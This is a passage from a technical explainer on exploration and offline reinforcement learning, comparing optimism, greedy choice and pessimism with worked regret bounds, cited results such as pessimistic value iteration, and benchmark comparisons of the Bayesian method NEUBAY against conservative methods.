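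Looking only one step ahead can also be a mistake. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) examines a related rule that always takes the action with the largest immediate information gain. In one of its examples, pulling an arm already known to be bad twice would reveal the best arm, but the first pull reveals nothing, so the rule never pulls that arm.

Information-directed sampling has since been applied to problems with other kinds of structure. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (Elahi, Kocaoglu and Ghasemi, 2026) studies agents that know which variables influence which. In medicine, for example, such an agent can predict the effects of treatments it chooses by using data on patients whose treatments it did not choose. The paper's method outperformed existing ones in simulations, but its worst-case regret bound does not reflect the benefit of this data sharing.

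### How long the optimum takes to pay off

All these comparisons concern how regret grows after many rounds, which in the three-arm example means tens of millions. The optimist pulls arm 2 about 8 log T times, and each of its other mistakes adds only 0.0001 to its regret, so its expected regret is at most about 8 log T + 0.0001T.

| Rounds T | Loss under the optimal allocation | Most the optimist can lose |
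|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,700 | 80 |
| 1 million | 7,100 | 210 |
| 100 million | 9,400 | 10,100 |
| 10 billion | 11,800 | 1,000,000 |

The optimist is ahead until about 90 million rounds. Before then, the agent loses more by establishing that arm 3 is worse than arm 1 than it could lose by confusing them. At 10 billion rounds, the optimist's loss, estimated from the long-run rate, is around 450,000, which is below the maximum in the table but still far above the optimum.

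Jun and Zhang make this objection in general form. They imagine an oracle that knows the true model and follows the optimal allocation from the start, pulling an informative arm whenever it has had fewer pulls than the allocation requires. In the example above, the oracle would pull arm 2 in each of roughly the first 4,300 rounds. If arm 3 is replaced by (1 − τ, bτ), with b about √T and τ small enough, the optimal number of pulls of arm 2 becomes 2b² log T, which is more than T. The oracle then pulls arm 2 in every round and its regret is T, while an optimist's worst-case regret is still of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

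Jun and Zhang wrote that every asymptotically optimal algorithm they knew of had the same weakness. The algorithm Kirschner and colleagues published the same year avoids it by pulling an informative, low-reward arm only with probability proportional to the reward at stake. An algorithm can therefore have both asymptotic and worst-case guarantees. However, the lower-order terms in its asymptotic bound can grow exponentially as the smallest gap shrinks, so the proof doesn't show that it outperforms optimism within a realistic number of rounds.

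More recent work casts doubt on the long-run limit as a benchmark. In *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, Balsubramani (2026) ran standard algorithms on bandit problems built from real data such as film ratings. The asymptotically optimal ones lost less than the limit at every horizon tested. The limit therefore overstates how much exploration an agent needs in practice, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem holds only as T grows without bound.

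### The cost of finding the informative arm

An agent may also have to search for the most informative arm. *Instance-Optimality in Interactive Decision Making* (Wagenmaker and Foster, 2023) gives an example with A ordinary arms and N signal arms that give no reward. Pulling one particular signal arm returns the index of the best ordinary arm about nine times in ten, while the other signal arms return a random index. An agent that knew which signal arm to trust could find the best ordinary arm with only a few pulls of it, but otherwise the agent may have to try all N.

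The long-run limit leaves out the regret from this search because it doesn't grow with T. But with 10 ordinary arms, 100,000 signal arms and a million rounds, the search could easily add 25,000 to the regret, while an agent that ignored the signal arms would have regret on the order of √(AT), or about 3,200. Optimism has an advantage here because it doesn't choose arms for the information they provide.

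Wagenmaker and Foster measure the difficulty of the search with the Allocation-Estimation Coefficient. It is roughly the time the best possible exploration needs to rule out the models for which the agent's planned allocation would be wrong. Their algorithm mixes the planned allocation with this exploration. Following the plan adds little regret when it is nearly optimal, and the exploration soon reveals when it isn't.

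For Markov decision processes, earlier guarantees of this kind held only after a number of rounds doubly exponential in the number of states. With five states, exp(exp(5)) is about 10⁶⁴. The new algorithm's bound adds a term that is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps. This is a large improvement, but the optimal term dominates the bound only once log T exceeds the added term's coefficient, so the required T can still be exponentially large. Wagenmaker and Foster also prove that, under certain technical conditions, any algorithm that learns a near-optimal allocation has a similar requirement.

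### Where optimism explores well enough

The three-arm problem is hard for an optimist because the arms it favors all point in nearly the same direction. If the agent can instead choose any point on a sphere, there are nearly optimal actions on every side of the best one, and trying them provides information about all the weights. *A Unified Optimism-Agnostic Framework for Linear Bandits over Spherical Action Sets* (2026) proves that regret is of order √T log T if the agent's information grows at least as fast as √t in every direction and its actions stay close enough to the best one. Variants of the upper confidence bound and Thompson sampling meet these conditions. In the three-arm problem, by contrast, the optimist's pulls of arm 2 provide only about 8 log T units of information about the second weight.

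Algorithms that don't use optimism can also get a good worst-case rate. *Linear Bandits on Ellipsoids* (2025) presents a non-optimistic algorithm, the first proven to match the best possible worst-case rate when the actions form an ellipsoid. It also avoids the heavy computation that optimism can require with continuous actions.

The case for pulling informative but bad arms depends heavily on the model class being right. In the three-arm example, data on arm 2 help estimate arm 3's reward only because the rewards are exactly linear. If arm 3's reward were just over 0.0001 higher than the linear formula predicts, it would be the best arm, and no amount of data on the other two arms would reveal this.

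## Why does a fixed dataset call for pessimism?

An agent with a fixed dataset can't correct an overestimate by experimenting, so it has to guard against overestimates in advance. Pessimism does this, and the loss that remains depends on how well the data cover a good policy.

### The optimizer's curse

The option with the highest estimate is often one whose estimate is too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chosen option is worth less than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. In one example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with standard deviation one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision-maker expects an average gain of 0.85 but gains nothing. With thirty such options, the highest estimate averages about 2.

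In that example the decision-maker loses nothing, because all the options are equally good. The curse does more harm when the data cover the options unevenly. Suppose a log contains 10,000 observations of an arm with mean 1 and a single observation of each of 99 arms with mean 0, all with noise of standard deviation 1. The highest of the 99 single observations averages about 2.5 and is almost certain to be above 1, so a greedy agent nearly always picks an arm with mean 0. Another million observations of the good arm wouldn't help, because the errors are in the other 99 estimates.

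Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025) point out in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the estimated value of the best policy is too high on average, even when the agent can evaluate any single policy without bias. With a finite dataset, only estimates that are deliberately too low can reduce this error. Smith and Winkler's own Bayesian remedy pulls each estimate towards what the decision-maker expected beforehand, so it needs a prior.

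### The pessimist's inequality

As before, write w_i for the confidence width of arm i, and U_i and L_i for its upper and lower values. Assume again that every interval contains the true mean. The pessimist picks arm a, which has the highest lower value, and the best arm has lower value L_*. Then:

1. μ_a ≥ L_a, because arm a's interval contains its mean.
2. L_a ≥ L_*, because the agent chose the arm with the highest lower value.
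3. L_* = U_* − 2w_*, by the definition of the width.
4. U_* ≥ μ*, because the best arm's interval contains its mean.

Putting these together gives

μ* − μ_a ≤ 2w_*.

This is the optimist's inequality with the best arm's width in place of the chosen arm's.

| Rule | Most that one choice can lose |
|---|---|
| Optimism | 2w_a |
| Greedy choice | w_a + w_* |
| Pessimism | 2w_* |

An optimist tends to choose an arm with a wide interval, and offline it can't collect the data that would narrow it. A pessimist's loss depends instead on how well the data cover the best arm, and that coverage is fixed before the agent chooses. A pessimist that could experiment would gain little, because it would keep pulling the arm with the highest lower bound and might never narrow the best arm's interval.

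In the example with 100 arms and a 5 percent chance of failure, the width is about 0.04 for the good arm and 3.9 for each of the others. The good arm's lower value is about 0.96. Among the others, the arm with the highest estimate has a lower value of about 2.5 − 3.9 = −1.4, so the pessimist picks the good arm.

The same four steps work with any other arm c in place of the best one, so the agent's choice is at most 2w_c worse than arm c. If the log barely covers the best arm, the pessimist may not choose it, but it still does nearly as well as the best of the well-covered arms. Jiang and Xie (2025) make the general point in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that an agent maximising a lower bound loses at most the amount by which it underestimates the best policy. This guarantee for pessimism does not rule out that other rules do as well.

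### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the argument to Markov decision processes. They begin by splitting the suboptimality of any policy into three parts. For a bandit, the split is

μ* − μ_a = (μ̂_a − μ_a) + (μ* − μ̂_*) + (μ̂_* − μ̂_a).

The spurious correlation, μ̂_a − μ_a, is the amount by which the agent overestimates its chosen arm. It would average zero if the agent chose its arm without looking at the data, but the agent chose this arm because its estimate was high. The intrinsic uncertainty, μ* − μ̂_*, is the amount by which the agent underestimates the best arm. It averages zero because which arm is best doesn't depend on the data. The optimisation error, μ̂_* − μ̂_a, is never positive for an agent that picks the arm with the highest estimate.

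In the 100-arm example, the greedy agent's spurious correlation is about 2.5, its intrinsic uncertainty is close to 0, and its optimisation error is about −1.5. These add up to the loss of 1.

When a problem has several steps, the agent's error at a state and action is the difference between its computed Q and the value it would have computed from the true rewards and transition probabilities, using the same value estimates for the next step. The spurious correlation is the sum of the overestimates along the path the agent's own policy takes, and the intrinsic uncertainty is the sum of the underestimates along the path of the optimal policy.

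Jin and colleagues remove the spurious correlation with an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration, or PEVI. It is UCBVI with the bonus turned into a penalty, except that the agent runs it once, on a fixed log, instead of before every episode. At each step h, the agent computes

Q_h(s, a) = estimated reward + average estimated value of the next state − Γ_h(s, a),

where Γ_h(s, a) is the penalty, and limits the result to between 0 and H − h + 1.

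The penalty has to satisfy one condition. With probability at least 1 − ξ, it must be at least as large as the error in the sum of the first two terms, for all states, actions and steps at once. The computed Q is then never too high, so the spurious correlation is zero or negative. It is also never too low by more than 2Γ_h(s, a), since the estimate may already be too low by one penalty before the agent subtracts another. What remains is

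suboptimality ≤ 2 Σ_h E_π*[Γ_h(s_h, a_h)],

where E_π* averages over the states and actions that the optimal policy π* would meet in the true environment. The penalties that count are those along the best path, whereas in UCBVI the bonuses that count are those along the agent's own path.

For example, suppose that actions have predictable results, that the penalty is b/√N for a state and action recorded N times, and that the best route takes five steps. If the log contains each step 400 times, the bound is 2 × 5b/20 = 0.5b. If one of the steps appears only 4 times, the bound rises to 1.4b. The counts for states off the best route don't affect the bound, even though the agent doesn't know which route is best. Jin and colleagues call this the oracle property.

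The theorem makes no assumption about coverage. It requires only that the data come from the environment in which the agent will act, and the actions may have been chosen in any way, even adversarially. But if the data don't include an action that the optimal policy takes, the penalty for that action is large and the bound may give no useful guarantee.

### The linear case and its lower bound

When rewards and transitions are linear in d features, the penalty is β times the unfamiliarity √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). Here φ is the feature vector of the state and action, and Λ is the matrix V from the online analysis, computed from the logged data. Jin and colleagues prove that β of order dH times the square root of a logarithm is large enough.

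Jin and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any algorithm, there is a linear problem and a dataset on which its suboptimality is, on average, at least a constant times the sum of the unfamiliarities along the optimal path. So no algorithm can avoid the intrinsic uncertainty on every problem. They describe PEVI as minimax optimal up to factors of the dimension d and horizon H, but these factors are large. With 20 features and 10 steps, dH is 200. If the log covers the optimal policy well, PEVI's suboptimality bound is of order d^(3/2)H²/√K for K logged episodes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reducing this bound to 1 out of a possible 10 takes about 80 million episodes.

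Some of this slack comes from crude penalties. In problems with finitely many states and no features, the simple penalty for a state and action recorded n times is of order H/√n, as if the future reward could always vary across its whole range. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, replace H with the estimated standard deviation of the reward plus the next state's value, and add a smaller term of order H/n. In a deterministic environment the standard deviation is zero, so the error shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. Yin and Wang also prove a nearly matching lower bound for individual problems, which is stronger than a bound for the worst problem alone.

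### Covering one good policy or all of them

A standard measure of coverage is the concentrability coefficient C_π. For each state-action pair, divide how often it would occur under a policy π by how often it appears in the data; C_π is the largest of these ratios. If C_π is 2, every pair appears in the data at least half as often as it would occur under π. If a pair that would occur under π never appears in the data, C_π is infinite.

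Jiang and Xie prove that the suboptimality of a greedy method shrinks like √(C/n), where C is the largest C_π of any policy the agent might choose. For a pessimistic method, C is instead the C_π of whichever policy we compare it with, so the method needs only single-policy coverage rather than all-policy coverage.

The difference can be very large. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions 20 times in a row, and every sequence of choices leads somewhere different. There are 2²⁰ routes, or about a million, and in any log at least one of them has a C_π of 2²⁰ or more. Now suppose that half of 10,000 logged episodes follow one good route. For that route, C_π is at most 2, so √(C/n) is at most about 0.014. For the worst-covered route, √(C/n) is at least 10. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the pessimist's guarantee is the first figure and the greedy agent's is the second.

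With single-policy coverage, a pessimistic agent can do more than imitate the data. If the log also contains thousands of episodes of poor driving, an imitator copies those too. A pessimistic agent can use the recorded rewards to identify them as low-reward episodes, and its guarantee still depends only on how well the log covers good driving.

Learning from a fixed dataset requires a suitable class of value functions as well as good coverage. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, reviews a result by Wang and colleagues in which the model class contains the true value function of every policy (realizability) and the data cover every direction in feature space. Even then, any algorithm may need on the order of (d/2)^H samples, where d is the number of features and H is the number of steps. With 20 features and 10 steps, that is ten billion samples. The agent computes each step's values from its own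 estimates for the next step, so errors can multiply as it works backward from the last step. Realizability alone therefore protects less against error here than in ordinary regression.

### Pessimism over all consistent value functions

PEVI applies its penalty separately at every state and action, so it may assume worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose a policy leads to states X and Y with equal probability. The agent knows that their rewards average 0.5, but not which is higher, and each could be as low as 0.1. With separate penalties, the agent values both states, and therefore the policy, at 0.1. But the policy is always worth 0.5, because if one state is worth 0.1, the other must be worth 0.9. The agent would therefore choose a safe alternative worth 0.4 over the policy and give up 0.1 in expected reward.

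Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by being pessimistic about whole value functions. The true value function of a policy π satisfies the Bellman equation, which makes the value of each state and action equal to the expected reward plus the expected value of what follows under π. For each π, the agent keeps every function in its class that satisfies this equation closely enough on the data. These functions form the version space of π. The agent then chooses the policy that maximises

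the minimum of f(s₁, π) over all f in the version space of π,

where f(s₁, π) is the value that f gives to π in the initial state s₁. The true value function of π is very likely to be in the version space, so the minimum is a valid lower bound. In the example, every consistent function gives the policy 0.5, and the agent correctly prefers it to the safe option.

When the agent checks the equation, the squared mismatch on the data also contains random variation in where each action led, and the size of this variation depends on the candidate f. The agent therefore subtracts the smallest error that any function in its class achieves on the same prediction problem. This gives the right answer if the class is Bellman complete, meaning that the Bellman update of any function in the class is also in the class. As Jiang and Xie stress, a richer class can violate this condition more than a smaller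 one, so adding functions doesn't always help.

Xie and colleagues' guarantee for the version-space method needs completeness only for the comparison policy. For all other policies, the class only has to contain the true value function. PEVI typically needs a stronger assumption, because subtracting a penalty can produce functions outside the class, and the class must contain the updates of those functions too. Even in linear problems, where both methods work, the version-space method needs fewer samples, by a factor of order d, than an earlier penalty-based method when there are few actions.

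The disadvantage is the amount of computation, because the method, taken literally, searches over every policy and, for each one, every consistent value function. Xie and colleagues also give a practical version that alternates between finding the lowest consistent value function for the current policy and shifting the policy's probabilities towards the actions to which that function gives high values. With linear features, the first step is a convex quadratic programme, which computers can solve efficiently, but with neural networks it is much harder.

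### Why overestimates do more harm than underestimates

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, reach pessimism from a more general inequality. Suppose an agent wants to maximise f but can only maximise an estimate of it. Its loss is at most

min over x of (suboptimality of x + underestimate of x) + max over x of (overestimate of x).

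The minimum is small if there is one good option that the agent doesn't badly underestimate, so underestimating many others may do no harm. The maximum is small only if the agent doesn't badly overestimate any option, and overestimating even one can ruin the decision.

They argue that real problems are usually close to this worst case. There are many more bad policies than good ones, and far too many policies for a dataset to contain much information about most of them. A greedy agent will probably overestimate some of these policies and choose one, which will probably be bad.

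The pessimistic agent subtracts a fraction α of each policy's uncertainty from its estimated value, so α = 0 is greedy and α = 1 is fully pessimistic. The bound on the agent's suboptimality includes 1 + α times the good policy's uncertainty plus 1 − α times the largest uncertainty of any policy. If the good policy is optimal and these uncertainties are 0.05 and 2, the bound is 2.05 for the greedy agent and 0.1 for the fully pessimistic one.

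| α | From the good policy | From the most uncertain policy | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 2.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 1.00 | 1.075 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

Buckman and colleagues write that the best α generally lies between the extremes. Their worst-case bound doesn't support this, because it never gets worse as α rises to 1. The case for milder pessimism therefore has to rest on typical performance.

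They also compare penalties for uncertainty with penalties for departing from the policy that collected the data. The second kind is easier to use with neural networks, but it amounts to treating every unfamiliar choice as maximally uncertain. Because this penalty doesn't shrink as data accumulate, the agent may never reach the optimal policy, even with unlimited data.

Their experiments broadly agree with the theory. On four simplified Atari games with 500,000 recorded transitions each, a greedy agent did well when the data came from varied behaviour and badly when they came from a near-optimal player. An agent penalised for departing from the data imitated the near-optimal player and did somewhat better than the more varied behaviour it learned from. The exception was *Freeway*, where the penalised agent barely beat imitation, although the greedy agent was nearly optimal on moderately varied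 data.

### Pessimism in practice

Practical methods adopted pessimism at about the same time as the theory did. In 2020, Yu et al. and Kidambi et al. each learned a model of the environment from the log and penalised policies for going where the model was unreliable. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (2022) instead draws N models from the agent's beliefs at each step and uses the k-th lowest of the values they predict. A smaller k makes the agent more pessimistic.

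Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, needs no model of the environment. It adds a term to the training objective that lowers the values of actions the data may not support. Clipped double Q-learning, from 2018, trains two value networks and uses the lower of their predictions. Che notes that the lower of two numbers equals their average minus half the difference between them, so the networks' disagreement serves as a rough confidence width.

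These methods are only loosely connected to the guarantees. Che calls conservative Q-learning one of the best-performing offline algorithms, but its penalty doesn't keep the value function within a set that probably contains the true one. Jiang and Xie describe similar gaps in other methods. With a neural network, PEVI needs a valid confidence width at every state and action, and the common shortcut of applying the linear formula to the network's last layer loses the guarantee. Implementations of the version-space method usually fit values step by step, which makes it hard for pessimism about the initial state to influence the later steps. Many practical methods also train a separate policy network, and doing this efficiently with a guarantee is still an open problem.

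More exact methods tend to be slow. Li and colleagues construct the least pessimistic estimate that still keeps the risk of disappointment below a chosen level. Computing this estimate is NP-hard in general, and their algorithm's running time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. The algorithm still performed competitively with existing methods on standard test problems. Both main theoretical designs, PEVI and the version-space algorithm, remain in use as components. *OPRIDE* (2026), which learns from preferences between recorded behaviours, has versions built on each.

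## Is pessimism the only justified choice with a fixed dataset?

Xiao and colleagues argue that the usual standards of optimality give no particular reason to prefer pessimism, despite its guarantee. They study a bandit with fixed counts n_i and means between 0 and 1, and measure the expected suboptimality of the single arm the agent picks.

### The same worst case for every rule

A rule is minimax optimal if its expected loss in the worst environment is within a constant factor of the lowest any rule can achieve. If the least-observed arm has n_min observations, then for every rule there is an environment in which its expected loss is at least a constant times 1/√n_min, because the data can't reliably show whether that arm is slightly better or slightly worse than another.

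Xiao and colleagues then take the family of rules that maximise μ̂_i + α/√n_i. For any α between −β and β, they prove that the expected loss is at most

12 √(log(k/δ)/n_min),

where δ is the chance that an interval fails, which the proof sets equal to four times the largest width. This covers full pessimism, full optimism, greedy choice and everything in between. It even covers a rule that is optimistic about some arms and pessimistic about others. The bound exceeds the best possible one only by a factor of order √log(kn), where n is the total number of observations.

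If the intervals are valid, each arm's average is within one width of its mean. The bonus or penalty shifts that average by at most one more width, so each arm's score is within two widths of its mean. The agent picks the arm a with the highest score, so it loses at most 2w_a + 2w_*, which is at most four times the largest width.

With ten arms and at least 10,000 observations of each, the bound is about 0.25. With 100 of each it is above 1, which is uninformative because the means lie between 0 and 1. The bound is also too loose to distinguish the rules. In the earlier log with 10,000 observations of a good arm and one of each of 99 bad ones, the bound of four widths is about 16 for all three rules, although the pessimist picks the good arm there and the greedy agent almost never does. The worst case depends only on the least-observed arm, which is the best arm in the pessimist's worst environment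 and a bad arm in the optimist's.

### Which logs favour which rule

Suppose three arms, A, B and C, have means of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. A skilled operator who nearly always chose A produced the first log, and an operator who nearly always avoided A produced the second. The table uses a width of 1/√n_i and, for simplicity, assumes that each arm's observed average equals its true mean.

| Arm | True mean | Trials in log 1 | Interval | Trials in log 2 | Interval |
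|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 400 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 4 | 0.30 to 1.30 |
| B | 0.5 | 4 | 0.00 to 1.00 | 400 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| C | 0.2 | 4 | −0.30 to 0.70 | 400 | 0.15 to 0.25 |

With the first log, the pessimist picks A and the optimist picks B. With the second, they switch. In both cases, the agent that picks B loses 0.3. The greedy agent picks A both times, but only because the example leaves out sampling error.

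Xiao and colleagues prove bounds that match this pattern. Apart from a small term for the chance of failure, each rule's expected loss is at most the minimum over all arms i of the following sums.

| Rule | Bound for arm i |
|---|---|
| Pessimism | Δ_i + 2w_i |
| Optimism | Δ_i + twice the largest width among arms worse than i |
| Greedy choice | Δ_i + w_i + the largest width among arms worse than i |

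To choose well, a pessimistic agent needs plenty of data on at least one good arm. An optimistic agent needs plenty of data on every arm worse than some good one, so that no bad arm can still look promising, and a greedy agent needs both kinds of data.

They simulated 100 arms with means spaced 0.01 apart, averaging over 500 runs, to check that actual losses behave like the bounds. Pessimism did best when the best arm, or the tenth best, supplied 30 percent of the data and the other arms shared the rest equally. Optimism did best when the best arm, or the ten best, had very little data and all the others had plenty.

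They also ask how common each kind of log is. Suppose the log covers a random set of m of the k arms perfectly and contains one observation of each of the others. Pessimism then has a better bound than optimism unless the covered arms are exactly the m worst. That is only one of the k!/(m!(k − m)!) possible sets, so pessimism has the better bound in at least a fraction 1 − 1/k of them. With ten arms and five covered, it has the better bound in 251 of the 252 sets.

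This comparison makes pessimism look better than it is when the log covers few arms. Suppose the log covers just one of ten. The pessimist picks that arm, which is equally likely to have any rank from best to worst. The optimist picks one of the other nine, guided slightly by the single observation of each. On average the two do about equally well, and pessimism is better in only about half the cases. Yet pessimism has the better bound in 90 percent of cases, because the optimist's bound assumes it picks the worst arm available to it. When the log covers more arms, pessimism actually performs better, because the pessimist can pick the best of several arms it knows well. In simulations where the log covered a quarter or half of the arms, the share of problems in which pessimism had the lowest actual loss quickly approached one as the number of arms grew.

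The calculation also assumes that an option's coverage in the data is unrelated to its quality. Logs usually come from people or programs that were trying to do well, which strengthens the case for pessimism, but a log of deliberate tests of suspect options would favour optimism.

### No rule is close to the best on every problem

For online bandits, Lai and Robbins's lower bound gives each problem its own benchmark, and some algorithms meet that benchmark on every problem. Xiao and colleagues look for an offline equivalent. Their benchmark for each environment is the lowest loss that any minimax optimal rule achieves there. They prove that no rule stays within a constant factor of this benchmark in every environment.

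The proof uses two arms and two environments, one in which arm 1 is better and one in which arm 2 is better by the same amount. For example, suppose the noise has standard deviation 1, the log contains 400 observations of arm 1 and 100 of arm 2, and the gap between the arms is 0.2. A pessimist with α = −2 picks arm 1 unless arm 2's average is more than 0.1 higher. An optimist with α = 2 picks arm 2 unless arm 1's average is more than 0.1 higher.

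| Rule | Expected loss if arm 1 is better | Expected loss if arm 2 is better |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimism | 0.0007 | 0.037 |
| Greedy choice | 0.0074 | 0.0074 |
| Optimism | 0.037 | 0.0007 |

Xiao and colleagues choose the two environments so that only the difference between the averages helps to tell them apart. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result on hypothesis testing, then shows that every rule loses at least the greedy agent's 0.0074 in at least one environment. That loss is at least ten times that of a rule that leans the right way for that environment. As the counts grow, this ratio grows exponentially in √n_min.

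The result is less damaging than the ratio suggests. With a hundred times as much data in the example, the greedy agent's loss is about 14 million times the pessimist's when arm 1 is better, but both losses are below 10⁻⁷⁰. All the rules in the comparison are minimax optimal, so each one's loss is at most a constant times 1/√n_min. The theorem rules out one way of ranking the rules, but it doesn't show that choosing the wrong one adds much loss when every arm has plenty of data. When some arm has very little, the choice matters for the simpler reason shown in the three-arm example.

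### A criterion that selects pessimism

To find a standard that does separate the rules, Xiao and colleagues divide the loss in each environment by a measure of its difficulty. This is the smallest expected error that a minimax optimal estimator can achieve in estimating the best arm's value, μ*, when it is already known which arm is best. An agent does well by this criterion if it loses little in environments where μ* is easy to estimate.

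Pessimism is nearly optimal under this criterion, since its loss is never more than about √log n times the difficulty. Optimistic and greedy agents have no such bound. Suppose the best arm has n_1 observations, a second arm has one, and the gap between them is 0.1. As n_1 grows, the difficulty goes to zero, but both agents keep picking the second arm a fixed share of the time, so their losses divided by the difficulty grow without limit.

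Whether this is a reason for pessimism depends on the reason for measuring difficulty that way. The same paper proves that the difficulty is always of order 1/√n_*, where n_* is the best arm's count. This is the best arm's width, w_*, without its logarithm, so the near-optimality of pessimism follows from dividing both sides of the pessimist's inequality, μ* − μ_a ≤ 2w_*, by roughly w_*.

A criterion that measured difficulty by the largest width among the inferior arms would select optimism. An optimist that picks an inferior arm a loses at most 2w_a, so its loss is never more than twice this difficulty. A pessimist has no such guarantee, because it can keep rejecting a best arm that has been observed only once, however much data it has on the others. So the weighting that selects pessimism restates what pessimism is good at. Xiao and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that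 the result "only provides a characterization of pessimism". They read Jin and colleagues' optimality result for pessimistic value iteration as another weighted criterion, with weights that depend on the uncertainty of the optimal policy.

The way datasets are produced favours one weighting over the other. As the case for single-policy coverage showed, a log is more likely to cover one good policy than every bad one. This is a strong practical argument, but it may not hold for a particular log.

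### Axioms for ambiguity aversion

Pessimism can also be defended using decision theory, without appealing to coverage. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for choosing between options with unknown probabilities. An agent that satisfies them acts as if it had a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, with no probabilities assigned to the distributions themselves. It picks the option whose lowest expected utility over the set is highest.

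Besides standard requirements such as consistent rankings, two axioms matter most. Certainty independence requires that the ranking of two options stay the same when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same sure outcome. Uncertainty aversion requires an agent that is indifferent between two options to like a coin toss between them at least as much as either one.

Suppose an urn contains red and black balls, and the agent knows only that the share of red is between 0.3 and 0.7. A bet that pays 100 if red is drawn has a worst-case expected value of 30, and so does the same bet on black. If the agent tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, its expected value is 50 whatever the urn contains. An agent that dislikes ambiguity strictly prefers the coin toss, while one that assigns a single probability of one half to red is indifferent.

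The axioms show that pessimism is a coherent attitude to unknown probabilities, but they don't give someone without that attitude a reason to adopt it. According to Xiao and colleagues, a user whose preferences follow the axioms must choose pessimistically. However, the axioms allow a credal set with only one member, and an agent with that set maximises expected utility. The axioms also don't specify how large the set should be after 400 observations, so they don't yield a particular confidence width. Reversing the uncertainty aversion axiom gives an agent that maximises the best case instead.

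### Safety relative to the old policy

A more practical defence of pessimism is that it protects against doing worse than the policy that collected the data, in a way that the other rules don't. Whoever owns the data can usually keep using that policy, and may care more about avoiding worse results than about finding the best arm.

As shown earlier, a pessimist is at most 2w_i worse than any arm i. Averaging this over the arms, in proportion to how often each appears in the log, gives

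value of the pessimist's arm ≥ value of the logged policy − 2β√(k/n).

The last term follows because the sum of the √n_i is at most √(kn), however unevenly the observations are divided among the arms. With ten arms, 100,000 observations and a 5 percent chance of failure, the pessimist falls short of the old policy by at most about 0.065. An optimist has no such guarantee, because it may well pick a very bad arm that was observed only once, however good the old policy was and however many observations the other arms have.

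Minimax analysis does not capture this difference because it compares every rule with the best arm, not with the old policy. For a hospital that already treats its patients reasonably well, the comparison with current practice may matter more.

Copying the old policy is also safe, so the aim must be to improve on it without much risk. Buckman and colleagues show that a penalty for departing from the log can easily defeat this aim. In problems where each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous one's, once the penalty reaches a fraction 1 − γ of its full strength, the agent imitates the log exactly. With γ = 0.99, that is 1 percent. If the old policy was poor, the agent then has little risk of doing worse but still performs poorly.

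### Averaging over models and adapting on deployment

A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to the models that fit the data and maximises its average return over them. Write J(π, m) for the expected total reward of policy π in model m. The two aims are then

pessimism: maximise over π the minimum of J(π, m) over plausible models m,

Bayesian: maximise over π the average of J(π, m) over the posterior, the agent's beliefs after seeing the data.

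The average is neither optimistic nor pessimistic about uncertainty itself. But the best Bayesian policy usually depends on what has happened since deployment, so it can try an uncertain action, see the result, and change course.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman et al., 2026) illustrates this with a two-armed bandit and an episode of 100 pulls. The dataset covers only arm 0, which gives a reward of 1 half the time. The agent represents its beliefs with a set of neural networks, whose predictions disagree about ten times as much for arm 1 as for arm 0. An agent with a large enough penalty for disagreement always pulls arm 0. The Bayesian agent tries arm 1 for a while, then sticks with whichever arm seems better.

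A simple version of that policy pulls arm 1 ten times and then commits. If arm 1 gives a reward 20 percent of the time, the policy loses about 3 out of an expected 50 rewards. If it does so 90 percent of the time, the policy gains about 40. The gain is this large because the agent has 90 pulls left to use what it learned. With a single irreversible choice, the Bayesian agent cannot adapt, so it picks the arm with the higher average reward under its beliefs. The log has no data on arm 1, so the agent's beliefs about that arm come entirely from the prior, or in practice from how the networks happen to extrapolate.

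### How the long-horizon method works

With neural networks, removing the penalty brings back overestimation. Ni and colleagues' algorithm, NEUBAY, controls it by imagining much longer futures. The agent picks one of 100 learned models, starts from a recorded history, and simulates H steps in that model. It then trains its value estimate towards

sum of the H imagined rewards, each discounted, + γ^H × estimated value at the end.

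The estimated value at the end is the term most likely to be overestimated. With γ = 0.99, its weight is 0.95 after 5 steps and about 0.05 after 300.

Model errors build up over long simulations, so NEUBAY stops a simulation when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the dataset. It also uses layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside each network, to limit how far the predicted state can move in one step. In most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the longer simulations ran for 64 to 512 steps, while earlier penalty-based methods often used 1 to 5. A network with a long memory then learns the policy from both real and simulated data.

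When the agent stopped earlier, at a level of disagreement that one in ten recorded steps exceeds, its average score on 12 datasets from simulated walking robots fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and its value estimates were far too high. NEUBAY is thus cautious about where it uses its models, although it doesn't subtract anything for uncertainty.

### Where conservative methods still win

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets from two standard collections, D4RL and NeoRL. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to expert behaviour.

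| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative model-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking robots | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL walking robots | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze navigation | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

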